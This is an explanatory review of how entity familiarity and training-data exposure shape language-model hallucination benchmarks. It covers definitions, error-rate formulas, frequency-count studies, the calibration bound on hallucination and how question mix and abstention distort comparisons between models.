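# Varying entity familiarity in benchmarks of language-model hallucination

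## Entities, familiarity and the ways of counting hallucinations

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of writing. Some of its output is fluent and plausible but false, and this is usually called hallucination. Researchers measure hallucination with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a rule for marking the replies. Many of the questions concern particular people, places, works or organisations. One name may appear thousands of times in a model's training text, another twice and a third never, so the model's score depends partly on which names the benchmark includes. Some designers deliberately vary familiarity by grouping names according to how familiar they are likely to be and scoring each group separately.

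In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) gave four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, the same prompt: "Who is X? Answer in one sentence". For the athletes, X was a famous name such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, a real but obscure name from the lower leagues, or an invented name in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz", with 42 names of each kind.

A wrong answer about Lewandowski is a failure of recall, because the facts almost certainly appeared many times in the training text and the model did not reproduce them. The smaller Bielik models erred mostly by embellishment. They identified a famous athlete correctly and then added an honour, in Lewandowski's case a world championship that he never won.

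A question about a lower-league player has a true answer, but the model's training data may contain only one line about him, or none. The fault then lies more in answering at all than in missing the fact. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that three chatbots, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles and years, all wrong.

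Roman Lewandowicz is invented, so there is nothing true to say about him. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) defines any information a model gives about a non-existent entity as hallucination, so the only good reply is to decline. "I don't know" is therefore a poor answer about Lewandowski, a reasonable one about the lower-league player and the right one about Lewandowicz. In 2,520 sampled answers from the Bielik models about athletes, Brzezinka's audit found only two refusals and one hedge. A single error rate over all 126 names would combine errors of recall with failures to decline, which are different faults.

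### What "familiar" can mean

An entity is a particular thing with a name: a person, place, organisation, work or product. The thing a name refers to is its referent. Jung and Gonen distinguish entities, which point to one existing object or event, from terms such as "nuclear chemistry", which stand for a general concept. An invented entity is a plausible name made up by a tester, who checks that it has no referent.

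Fictional characters can be familiar to a model even though they don't exist. The training text of any large model must mention Sherlock Holmes constantly, and questions about him have right answers within the stories. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly separates fictional entities, which probably appear in training text, from synthetic ones invented for the study. A tester who wants names that are absent from the training text needs synthetic entities.

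These benchmarks aim to vary entity familiarity, which researchers measure in several ways that do not always agree. The most direct measure is exposure, or how often the model's training text mentions an entity. Most of that text is used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. A later stage, post-training, refines the model's behaviour. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) could count exposure exactly because they worked with OLMo, a family of models whose complete training text is public. They searched 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each entity's name and aliases, after removing aliases that match too much unrelated text, such as "us" for the United States.

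Popularity is the attention an entity gets in the world. Mozafari and colleagues measured it by Wikipedia page views up to the end of 2024, when the training text also ended. They stopped there because interest in a place (their example is Greenland) can surge after the cut-off date, which raises its popularity but not a finished model's exposure to it.

Recognition is a model's treatment of a name as one it has met, which can show in its answers, in the probabilities it assigns to words or in its internal activity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked at internal activity in Google's Gemma 2 models. They found signals that come on almost exclusively at names about which the model can recall facts, and others that come on at names about which it cannot. One extra letter pulls recognition apart from exposure: "Michael Joordan" set off the unknown-name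 signal, though the basketball player Michael Jordan must be among the most-mentioned athletes in English. Recognition can part from popularity as well. The same researchers tried 283 song titles released after the models' cut-off, and the unknown-name signal came on more often. A worldwide hit from that list would be as new to the model as a flop. (They concede that some of the titles may have occurred in the training text anyway.)

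An entity is known to a given model if the model correctly answers a stated set of test questions about it. Ferrando and colleagues labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got every attribute wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. They point out that a model can guess an attribute correctly, or get the chosen attributes wrong while knowing others.

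None of the other measures guarantees that an entity is known. An agency photographer credited under thousands of news pictures has high exposure, but the text around her name may never mention where she was born. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted questions by the popularity of their subjects, measured in page views, and LLaMA-3-8B still hallucinated 48% of its answers in the most popular group.

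The gap between recognition and knowledge is widest in Brzezinka's data. A simple classifier using the internal activity of the smallest Bielik model could tell famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly (0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet that model got all five sampled answers right for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest model did so for 19. The marking was harsh and failed some answers only because they were cut short, but under a more lenient rule the counts were still only 6 and 33. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports a mechanism that would produce such errors. The model that Anthropic's researchers studied declines to answer by default, but signs of a familiar subject switch that default off. The model can then answer even when it lacks the particular fact.

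### Two definitions of hallucination

By one definition, a hallucination is a plausible factual error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster dictionary to that effect, and Kalai and colleagues speak of "plausible falsehoods". This definition compares a model's replies with the world, or in practice with a reference answer from a trusted source. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explicitly chose this standard for *AA-Omniscience*, their benchmark of 6,000 questions, and check replies against authoritative sources rather than the model's training data.

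*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucination from factuality, which is whether the output is true of the world. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with either the training data (extrinsic) or the user's input (intrinsic).

The two definitions classify outdated answers differently. In one example, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it gives the Tokyo Games of 2021. That answer was correct when the training text was written but is wrong by December 2024, because Paris held the Games that summer. It is a hallucination by the first definition but not by the second, since it is faithful to the training text. Bang and colleagues also give the opposite case, in which a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place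 according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true but is a hallucination because it contradicts the input.

Kalai and colleagues observe that if the training text contained only truths, it could not support any factual error, so every such error would count as a hallucination under both definitions. The stale answer is exempt under the second definition only because the text that supports it has gone out of date. Text that was wrong from the start has the same effect, since Bang and colleagues do not count a repeated falsehood as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. The two definitions can still give different results for a lucky guess. If the training data contains nothing about a minor athlete and a model happens to give his correct birthday, the answer is factually correct, but on a strict reading of the second definition it is a hallucination because it has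 no support.

The second definition makes familiarity part of the meaning of "hallucination". Suppose a model gives the wrong birthplace for a lower-league player. If its training text contained the right birthplace, the model failed to reproduce it. If the text contained no birthplace, the model made one up. If the text contained the same wrong birthplace, the model did not hallucinate. The reply is the same in all three cases, so nobody can classify it without knowing what the training text said about that player. Under the first definition, exposure may explain an error but doesn't determine whether there was one.

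Outsiders cannot apply the second definition directly because most developers keep their training text secret. Bang and colleagues instead use Wikipedia as a proxy for what models have presumably read, and invented entities for what they cannot have read. The first definition needs only a reference answer, but it also counts answers as errors when they have become outdated since the model's cut-off. Careful question-writing removes much of the disagreement. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark limited to questions whose answers do not change over time and which someone could answer by the end of 2023. Outdated answers to such questions are very unlikely, so a count of factual errors comes close to what supporters of either definition want to measure.

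### Three kinds of reply, three error rates

SimpleQA also supplied the marking scheme that many later benchmarks follow. A reply is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is wrong if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it hedges. It is an abstention, which SimpleQA labels "not attempted", if it does not fully give the reference answer but does not contradict it either. One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is wrong, and "I don't know" is an abstention.

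Benchmarks define the grades slightly differently. *Cortex* (2026) keeps the three grades but counts incomplete answers as "incorrect" and very vague ones as "not attempted". Jackson and colleagues add a fourth grade for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. A model that replies "in the autumn" when asked for an exact birthday may therefore lose a point on one benchmark but not on another.

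There are three ways to calculate an error rate from the graded replies. Here c is the number of correct replies, w the number of wrong replies and a the number of abstentions.

- Wrong answers over all questions: w / (c + w + a).
- Wrong answers over attempted questions: w / (c + w). Bang and colleagues report this one.
- Wrong answers over all questions not answered correctly: w / (w + a). This is the "hallucination rate" of Jackson and colleagues, who also count partly correct answers in the denominator.

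The table gives all three as percentages for three models from 2024, calculated from the shares of replies that Wei and colleagues published.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 79.4 | 20.7 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 98.4 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 53.0 | 83.9 |

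Claude 3 Haiku is the best of the three models by two of the rates and the worst by the other. It abstained on three-quarters of the questions, which kept its wrong answers few, but four in five of the answers it gave were wrong. Someone deciding whether to believe a model's answer needs the rate over attempted questions. The rate over questions not answered correctly measures how often a model that lacked the right answer gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. GPT-4o almost never abstained, so its figure for this rate would be close to 100% regardless of how much it knew.

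That last rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not get right, though readers easily take it for the share of all answers that are wrong. In the results of Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, which tied for the highest of any model they tested. It did not get 61% of the questions right, and 81% of those were wrong answers, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly.

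Two further rates deal with abstention. The false refusal rate is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. The false acceptance rate is the share of questions about invented entities that the model answers as if the entity existed. Neither is informative alone, since a model that always abstained would have a false acceptance rate of zero but a false refusal rate of 100%. Bang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of the answerable questions and accepted 13% of the invented entities, while Mistral-7B refused 8% and accepted 86%. These two models could differ only in how readily they abstain. GPT-4o refused 4% and accepted 42%, both lower than Mistral-7B's rates, so it must have been better at telling real names from invented ones.

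A refusal should be called "false" only if the model had a chance to learn the answer. A question about a lower-league player is answerable in the sense that an answer exists, but a model trained on nothing about him should abstain. Bang and colleagues therefore draw their answerable questions from Wikipedia, assuming that the models were trained on it. False acceptance doesn't have this problem, but it is also reported under other names. Jung and Gonen's "hallucination rate", for example, is the share of questions about non-existent things on which a model fails to abstain.

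## How exposure in training data affects factual recall

Grouping test questions by the familiarity of their subjects is useful only if models answer more accurately about subjects that appear more often in their training data. When the training text is public, researchers can check this by counting how often each subject appears and comparing the counts with the accuracy of the model's answers.

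### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, made one of the first large counts of this kind. They used entity linking, in which a program identifies what each name in a text refers to and gives it a fixed identifier, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as one person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The researchers also linked the entities in the questions and answers of two existing quiz collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They counted a training document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the question's entity and the answer's. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are Dante and Florence.

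A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something useful, and the remaining 40% did not help. The number of documents that mention both entities is therefore a noisy measure of how often the fact appears in a model's training data.

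Even so, accuracy rises steadily with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly at about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% at about 10,000. The researchers excluded questions with no relevant documents because a count of zero probably meant a linking error, so the results do not cover facts absent from the training data.

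Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves by looking at the human annotators of Natural Questions, who could see a supporting text. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and language models showed roughly the same pattern when given the supporting paragraph. This suggests that questions about rare facts are, if anything, easier when the supporting text is provided.

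To test for a causal effect, the researchers first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to them and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few, so the deletion made little difference there.

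This is good evidence that training on text about a question makes a model more likely to answer it correctly, but the experiment has two weaknesses. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. Deleting every document that names both Dante and Florence also removes much of the other text about Dante, so the experiment cannot show whether accuracy fell because the model saw fewer mentions of him or fewer statements of his birthplace.

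Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Across the BLOOM family, accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant training documents rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy. The paper's introduction puts the size needed at 10^15. Both figures are extrapolated from models from 2022 and earlier, so neither is much use as a forecast.

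### Finer counts on open corpora

Text often refers to an entity without using its name. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labels about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia. The labels come from Wikipedia's hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that works out what "he" or "the team" refers to. In the article on the American footballer Josh Allen, the labels assign one "Buffalo" to his team and another to the city. A text search for an entity's names and aliases handles such cases badly. When the researchers retrieved many passages per entity, only 27% of those found by one such search were about the entity, compared with at least 97% of those found using the labels.

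The researchers then trained twelve small models on this labelled text. They tested the models on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of widely varying popularity, and counted the passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer. The table compares the percentages of questions answered correctly by their models and by four others of similar size.

| Model | All PopQA questions | Subject and answer often appear together |
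|---|---|---|
| LMEnt | 7.4 | 66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.7 | 67 |
| OLMo-1B | 10.4 | 66 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 13.9 | 74 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 14.9 | 73 |

The LMEnt models were trained on at most 4.7% as much text as models of similar size, yet they roughly match Pythia and OLMo-1B on frequent facts. Overall scores are low because most PopQA questions concern rare facts. The best overall score is twice the worst, and Gottesman and colleagues attribute most of the gap between LMEnt and the two strongest models to rare facts.

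Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models of four designs, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia text. For each fact, they counted the sentences in that text that mention both halves, such as Uganda and Kampala. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. For the capital of Uganda, they wrote one sentence for each candidate city and took the one the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The eight models got 26% to 33% right for facts mentioned in fewer than 1,024 training sentences and 79% to 89% right for the rest.

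They also fitted a formula for the probability that a model answers correctly about a fact found in x sentences:

p(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here α differs from model to model, and a higher value means the model learns more from each sentence. The best of the eight, a version of Llama with 360 million parameters, had an α of 0.12. The formula predicts that this model will answer correctly 12% of the time for a fact with no counted sentences, 19% with one, 34% with 10, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. The 12% at zero presumably reflects educated guesses and sentences that the count missed. The formula underestimates accuracy for frequent facts. The model got 85% right for facts with more than 1,024 sentences, while the formula predicts that accuracy only at about three million.

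The two Wikipedia studies differ on when model size helps. Christoph and colleagues found that it helped with rare facts and made little difference to frequent ones. Gottesman and colleagues found that it helped when subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages and made little difference below that. The tests may explain the difference, since choosing an answer from a list is easier than producing it. A larger model could store a rare fact well enough to pick it from a list but not well enough to recall it unaided. That would fit other evidence that models often store rare facts without being able to recall them.

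The link between frequency and recall appears early in training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested saved copies of one model, OLMo-7B, on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. They counted the training documents that contain both the subject and the answer. In the last copy, which had read about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of this count correlated with the probability of recall at 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens but had already reached 0.95 after about 125 billion. (Merullo and colleagues, whose work they cite, found that frequency also predicts when a model represents a fact in a simple linear form.)

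Despite this high correlation, document counts don't reliably predict whether the model will recall a particular fact. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been right almost as often.

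In the other languages, the model recalled many facts that fell below the cut-off, including 384 in Catalan, compared with 7 in English. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer, meaning that the model learned the fact from English text and could use it in Catalan. In support, they found that the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. Many of the successes concerned continents and religions, which have few possible answers, so some may be lucky guesses. A count in one language understates what a multilingual model has had a chance to learn.

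Models also forget facts during training. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps and found that it learned and lost more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. In the group with over 1,000 shared passages, it lost 5.2%. A high passage count makes a finished model more likely to recall a fact, but the model may still lose facts that it recalled correctly halfway through training.

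### Mentions of an entity and mentions of a fact

The news photographer is credited often, but no text gives their birthplace, so their exposure is high and the frequency of that fact is zero. All the counts described so far are fact frequencies or approximations to them, because they require the subject and the answer to appear together.

Exposure and fact frequency usually rise together, since an entity with many mentions appears alongside many other names. Kandpal and colleagues separated the two. Across all their questions, accuracy correlated with the number of documents mentioning the question's entity and with the number mentioning the answer's entity. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy correlated with neither count. Further mentions of either entity apparently did not help when the text rarely connected the two.

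Gottesman and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing five possible predictors of accuracy on PopQA: the number of passages that mention the subject, the answer, or both, and the Wikipedia page views of the subject and of the answer. The number of passages that mention both correlated best with accuracy, including for models trained on more than Wikipedia. Fact frequency thus predicts recall better than exposure does, and exposure predicts recall mainly because it tends to rise with fact frequency. A benchmark that sorts questions by the exposure of their subjects will class the question about the photographer's birthplace as easy.

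How the text refers to the two entities may also matter. Among facts with more than 1,000 shared passages, the ones the largest LMEnt model got right had a higher proportion of passages that referred to both entities by name rather than as "he" or "the 47th president". This is only a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing it by replacing indirect mentions with names.

Exposure has its own effect on wrong answers. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is the larger country. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country they had seen more often. The public training text of the OLMo-2 models mentions France about 211 million times and Brazil 67 million, so a model following this rule would choose France, although Brazil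 is some 15 times larger. When the researchers rebuilt the training text so that every country appeared about equally often, the tendency became much weaker. With ordinary text, it faded as training went on but did not disappear completely.

These questions require a comparison, so the result may not carry over to plain recall. If it does, a model that lacks a fact will tend to answer with a name that appears often in its training data.

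### Invented people, with exposure set by the experimenter

Researchers using real text cannot fully separate how often a fact occurs from how, when and alongside what it occurs, so several groups have trained models on biographies of invented people, where they control all of this. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. They trained a model on all the biographies and taught it to answer questions about half of the people. They then tested whether it could answer the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were in its training data but without any questions about them.

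After 540 training passes through one fixed biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A larger model did no better after 1,350 passes. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order. When only the wording varied, accuracy was 41%.

Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal states to find out why. When a model had been trained on one fixed biography per person, its internal state after reading the name held almost no information about the employer. That information became available only just before the employer's name in the text, after the model had read the birth date, the university and the other details. In effect, the model had learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta, so a question that gives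 only the name does not lead it to the employer. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, all six facts were available as soon as it had read the name.

Repetition and variety are different kinds of exposure. A page copied onto a thousand websites adds a thousand mentions of its subject to the training data, but the copies may do little to help a model answer questions about it. Recall of facts about one person can also depend on how other people are covered. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several varied biographies for some people, whom they called celebrities, accuracy also rose for people with only one biography.

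All of their test people appeared in the training text. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted the same kind of biographies and also tested names the model had never seen. Their model learned in three stages. It first learned how often each answer, such as a university or city, occurred in the population. Its performance then stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. After that, it began to connect particular people with particular facts.

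The researchers also varied how evenly people appeared in the training data, from equal frequency to a distribution dominated by a few names. A moderately uneven distribution shortened the flat period, because the model could develop the mechanism for recall on the common names. It then slowed learning about everyone else, because models learn about the rarest people last.

A model's best strategy for a person it has never read about is to spread its probability over the possible answers in proportion to how common they are. The model that Zucchet and colleagues trained did roughly this until it began to learn individual facts, after which it confidently gave wrong birthplaces and employers for unseen people. They conclude that this kind of hallucination starts when a model begins to acquire knowledge. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had read about,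 so its confidence partly indicated which names were new. It had only 44 million parameters and was trained only on biographies, so it saw no examples of declining to answer.

When the researchers continued training the model on biographies of new people, it quickly forgot much of what it had learned about the original people, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the old biographies reduced this loss but did not prevent it.

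### Facts that occur only once

A theoretical argument links the rarity of facts in a training text to a minimum rate of hallucination. It starts from the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed during the Second World War. The method uses a sample to estimate how much of what a source produces has not yet appeared in that sample.

Suppose a text contains N statements of people's birthdays, all drawn independently from the same source. If one statement is set aside at random, the rest of the text lacks that person's birthday exactly when the text states it only once. The chance of this is the number of people whose birthday is stated once, divided by N. The statement set aside can stand in for the next one from the source, so this fraction estimates the chance that the next statement will be about someone whose birthday is missing from the text.

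For example, a text might contain 1,000 birthday statements, ten for each of 80 well-known people and one for each of 200 others. Statements that occur only once make up 20% of the total, so about 20% of further statements from the same source should concern people whose birthdays the text does not give. If asked for the birthdays in those further statements, a model that remembered the whole text would get about 80% right. It would have to guess the rest, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right each time, so about 19.9% of all its answers would be wrong.

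The 20% is a share of statements, not people. The text gives the birthdays of only 280 different people, and 200 of them (71%) are mentioned once. This ideal model remembers those 200 birthdays, so its errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the text. The number of people mentioned once only indicates how many others are missing.

The model in the example might avoid error by never producing a birthday that it had not read. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show why pretraining works against that. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies of real text. A model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it produces with a given probability together make up about the same share of real text. Birthdays already in the training text make up only 80% of future birthday statements. A model that gave them 100% of its output would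 be badly calibrated, so a calibrated one must give about 20% to birthdays it has not read. It cannot tell the true ones among these from the false ones, and there are 364 false dates for each true one, so nearly all of that 20% is wrong. The result has this form:

hallucination rate ≥ share of statements that occur once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink with more training text and more possible wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to question answering where "I don't know" is a permitted reply. Their example is birthdays with a 20% share.

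The argument assumes that the model is calibrated. This is reasonable straight after pretraining, but post-training can teach a model to abstain. A model that always declined to give a birthday would make no errors and would be badly calibrated, which the formula allows. The argument also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the text helps a model infer them. Birthdays nearly meet this condition, but nationalities do not, because a person's name often gives a clue. Finally, the questions must come up as often as the corresponding statements do in the training text. A benchmark that samples people uniformly from a long list will ask about obscure people far more often than ordinary text mentions them, so the 20% figure does not apply to it.

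The bound also assumes that the model remembers everything it has read once. The models that researchers have measured remember far less. BLOOM-176B failed on about three-quarters of the questions that had around 10 relevant training documents. The formula from Christoph and colleagues predicts that their best model would miss about four in five facts that it met in a single sentence, even when it chooses from a list of answers. These models' errors about obscure entities therefore involve many facts that were in the training text, as well as the missing facts that the theory counts.

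## Why familiarity distorts hallucination scores

Benchmarks usually summarise a model's errors in a single hallucination score. If models err more often about unfamiliar subjects, benchmarks differ in their mix of familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and models differ in what their training text contains, this score combines how much a model has learned about the subjects tested with how it responds when it lacks the information. The score alone cannot then show how much each contributes, which undermines the common reading of it as a measure of how readily the model makes things up.

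The frequency counts in public training text support the premise that errors depend on familiarity. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on how the mix of subjects varies between question collections. They used Wikipedia page views to rate the popularity of the correct answers in four collections on a scale from 0 to 1, and the collections clearly differed. In EntityQuestions, 53% of the answers scored below 0.1 and 7% above 0.7, while in WebQuestions, 39% scored below 0.1 and 10% above 0.7. These figures describe the answers rather than the entities the questions ask about, and they cover only questions suitable for the researchers' multiple-choice test.

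Models' training texts differ partly because web publishers can use a file called robots.txt to tell Google, OpenAI or Anthropic not to train on their pages. For *SimpleQA Verified*, a Google revision of OpenAI's SimpleQA, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) checked the source pages of 2,664 questions for such controls and removed 809 questions (30%) because the pages' publishers had adopted them. They point out that the answer to a niche question may appear on only a few websites. If one of those sites allows one developer and blocks another, the fact can be in one model's training text and missing from another's.

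### Knowledge and guessing in one number

A simple formula separates the two things that a score combines. Let k be the share of a benchmark's questions whose answers the model knows. Let a be the share of the other questions that it answers wrongly, and s the share of the known questions that it answers wrongly anyway. (Here a is a rate of wrong answers, not the number of abstentions it stood for earlier.) The share of all questions that the model answers wrongly is then:

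H = (1 − k)a + ks

The table applies the formula to two imaginary models.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers known (k) | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong when the answer is unknown (a) | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong when the answer is known (s) | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong answers to unknown questions, of all questions | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrong answers to known questions, of all questions | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Total wrong (H) | 9.8% | 11.0% |

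Model X has the better score because it rarely lacks an answer, even though it makes one up four times as often as Model Y when it doesn't know. On a benchmark of more obscure entities, Model X might know 50% of the answers and Model Y only 10%. With a and s unchanged, their scores would be 41% and 18.2%, so Model Y would have the better score.

OpenAI's models show something similar on AA-Omniscience. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 49% wrongly. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reports an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which means it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly (86% of the 43% it did not get right). The share of wrong answers fell by 12 points because the newer model answered more questions correctly. When it did not give the right answer, it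 gave a wrong one slightly more often than GPT-5 did (86% against 81%). The reasoning settings differed, so the comparison is approximate.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% in the same comparison. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 26 on the April 2026 leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues. These figures imply that it answered about 46% of the questions correctly and 20% wrongly. It gave fewer correct answers than GPT-5.5 but little more than half as many wrong ones.

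Nobody can observe k directly, because a correct answer may be a lucky guess and a model may abstain on a question it could have answered. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is an estimate of a, and would equal a exactly if the model never guessed correctly, never erred on a known question and never abstained on one. If the imaginary models in the table made no lucky guesses and never abstained on known questions, their hallucination rates would be 83% and 22%, close to the true values of a, 80% and 20%.

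Lucky guesses can make the estimate much worse. Suppose a model guesses at every unknown question and is right a quarter of the time. Then *a* is 75%, but the model's hallucination rate is 100%, because the denominator excludes correct guesses and contains only wrong answers.

A low hallucination rate doesn't imply much knowledge either. On the September 2026 leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. It hardly ever gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, but it could have achieved that by declining nearly every question.

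The value of a also depends on which unknown questions a benchmark asks. If signs of a familiar subject switch off a model's default refusal, as VentureBeat reported, the model might invent a birthplace for a half-familiar footballer but decline to give one for an unfamiliar footballer, though it knows neither birthplace. Instructions also affect a. Jackson and colleagues tell each model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer, which presumably lowers a. Separating k from a reduces the effect of familiarity on a score, but some of that effect remains in a.

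### The same model on different questions

The same model can get very different scores depending on the mix of questions. Suppose it errs on 10% of questions about the most popular entities (the head) and 60% of those about the least popular (the tail). Its error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% on a benchmark with 80% head and 20% tail questions, and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50% if those proportions are reversed.

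A rival model with error rates of 8% and 45% is better than the first model on both groups. If its developer tests it on the tail-heavy benchmark, its overall error rate is 37.6%, which looks much worse than the first model's 20% on the head-heavy one. Developers' error rates from different question sets are therefore a poor basis for comparing models.

The construction of SimpleQA Verified shows how the choice of questions can change a score, though this example concerns difficulty rather than familiarity. After correcting and balancing the questions, Haas and colleagues had 1,073 left. They then discarded 73 that leading models all answered correctly, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6.

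Revising the questions also changed the models' ranking. On the original SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 23.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini 20.5. On SimpleQA Verified, graded by the same program, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 18.7 and o4-mini rose to 23.4. One likely reason is that Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4 probably shares many knowledge gaps with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this selection would have lowered its score. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 also scored significantly lower on SimpleQA Verified.

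Artificial Analysis, where Jackson and colleagues work, revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026. The new leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out "saturated" questions, which models had come to answer too easily. The company warns that most models score lower because the questions changed, not because the models got worse. Claude Fable 5.1 is an exception, as its net score rose from 43 in September to 46 on the new version. Removing questions that a model got right cannot raise its net score, so the revision must also have removed some that Claude Fable 5.1 got wrong, or the model did better in a new run.

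### A reversal caused by abstention

Giving every model the same questions equalizes the mix of familiar and unfamiliar entities only if the error rate includes every question. A rate over attempted questions covers a different set for each model, because models abstain on different questions. The table shows two imaginary models that receive the same 100 head questions and 100 tail questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
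|---|---|---|
| Head questions attempted | 100 | 100 |
| Head questions wrong | 10 (10%) | 15 (15%) |
| Tail questions attempted | 100 | 20 |
| Tail questions wrong | 60 (60%) | 14 (70%) |
| Wrong, of all attempted | 70 of 200 (35%) | 29 of 120 (24%) |

Model B has a lower overall error rate than Model A, even though its rate is higher in both groups. This is because five-sixths of the questions it attempted were about head entities, compared with half for Model A. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

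One way to correct for familiarity is to standardise the scores, which means averaging the groups' error rates with the same weights for both models. With equal weights, Model A now does better, with an error rate of (10% + 60%) / 2 = 35% compared with (15% + 70%) / 2 = 42.5% for Model B.

The corrected comparison still isn't quite fair. Model A attempted all 100 tail questions, while Model B attempted only 20, which may have been the ones it was most likely to get right. If so, it would have erred on more than 70% of the other 80, and 42.5% underestimates how often it would be wrong if it had to answer everything. Standardising balances the numbers of head and tail questions, but it doesn't correct for the models attempting different tail questions.

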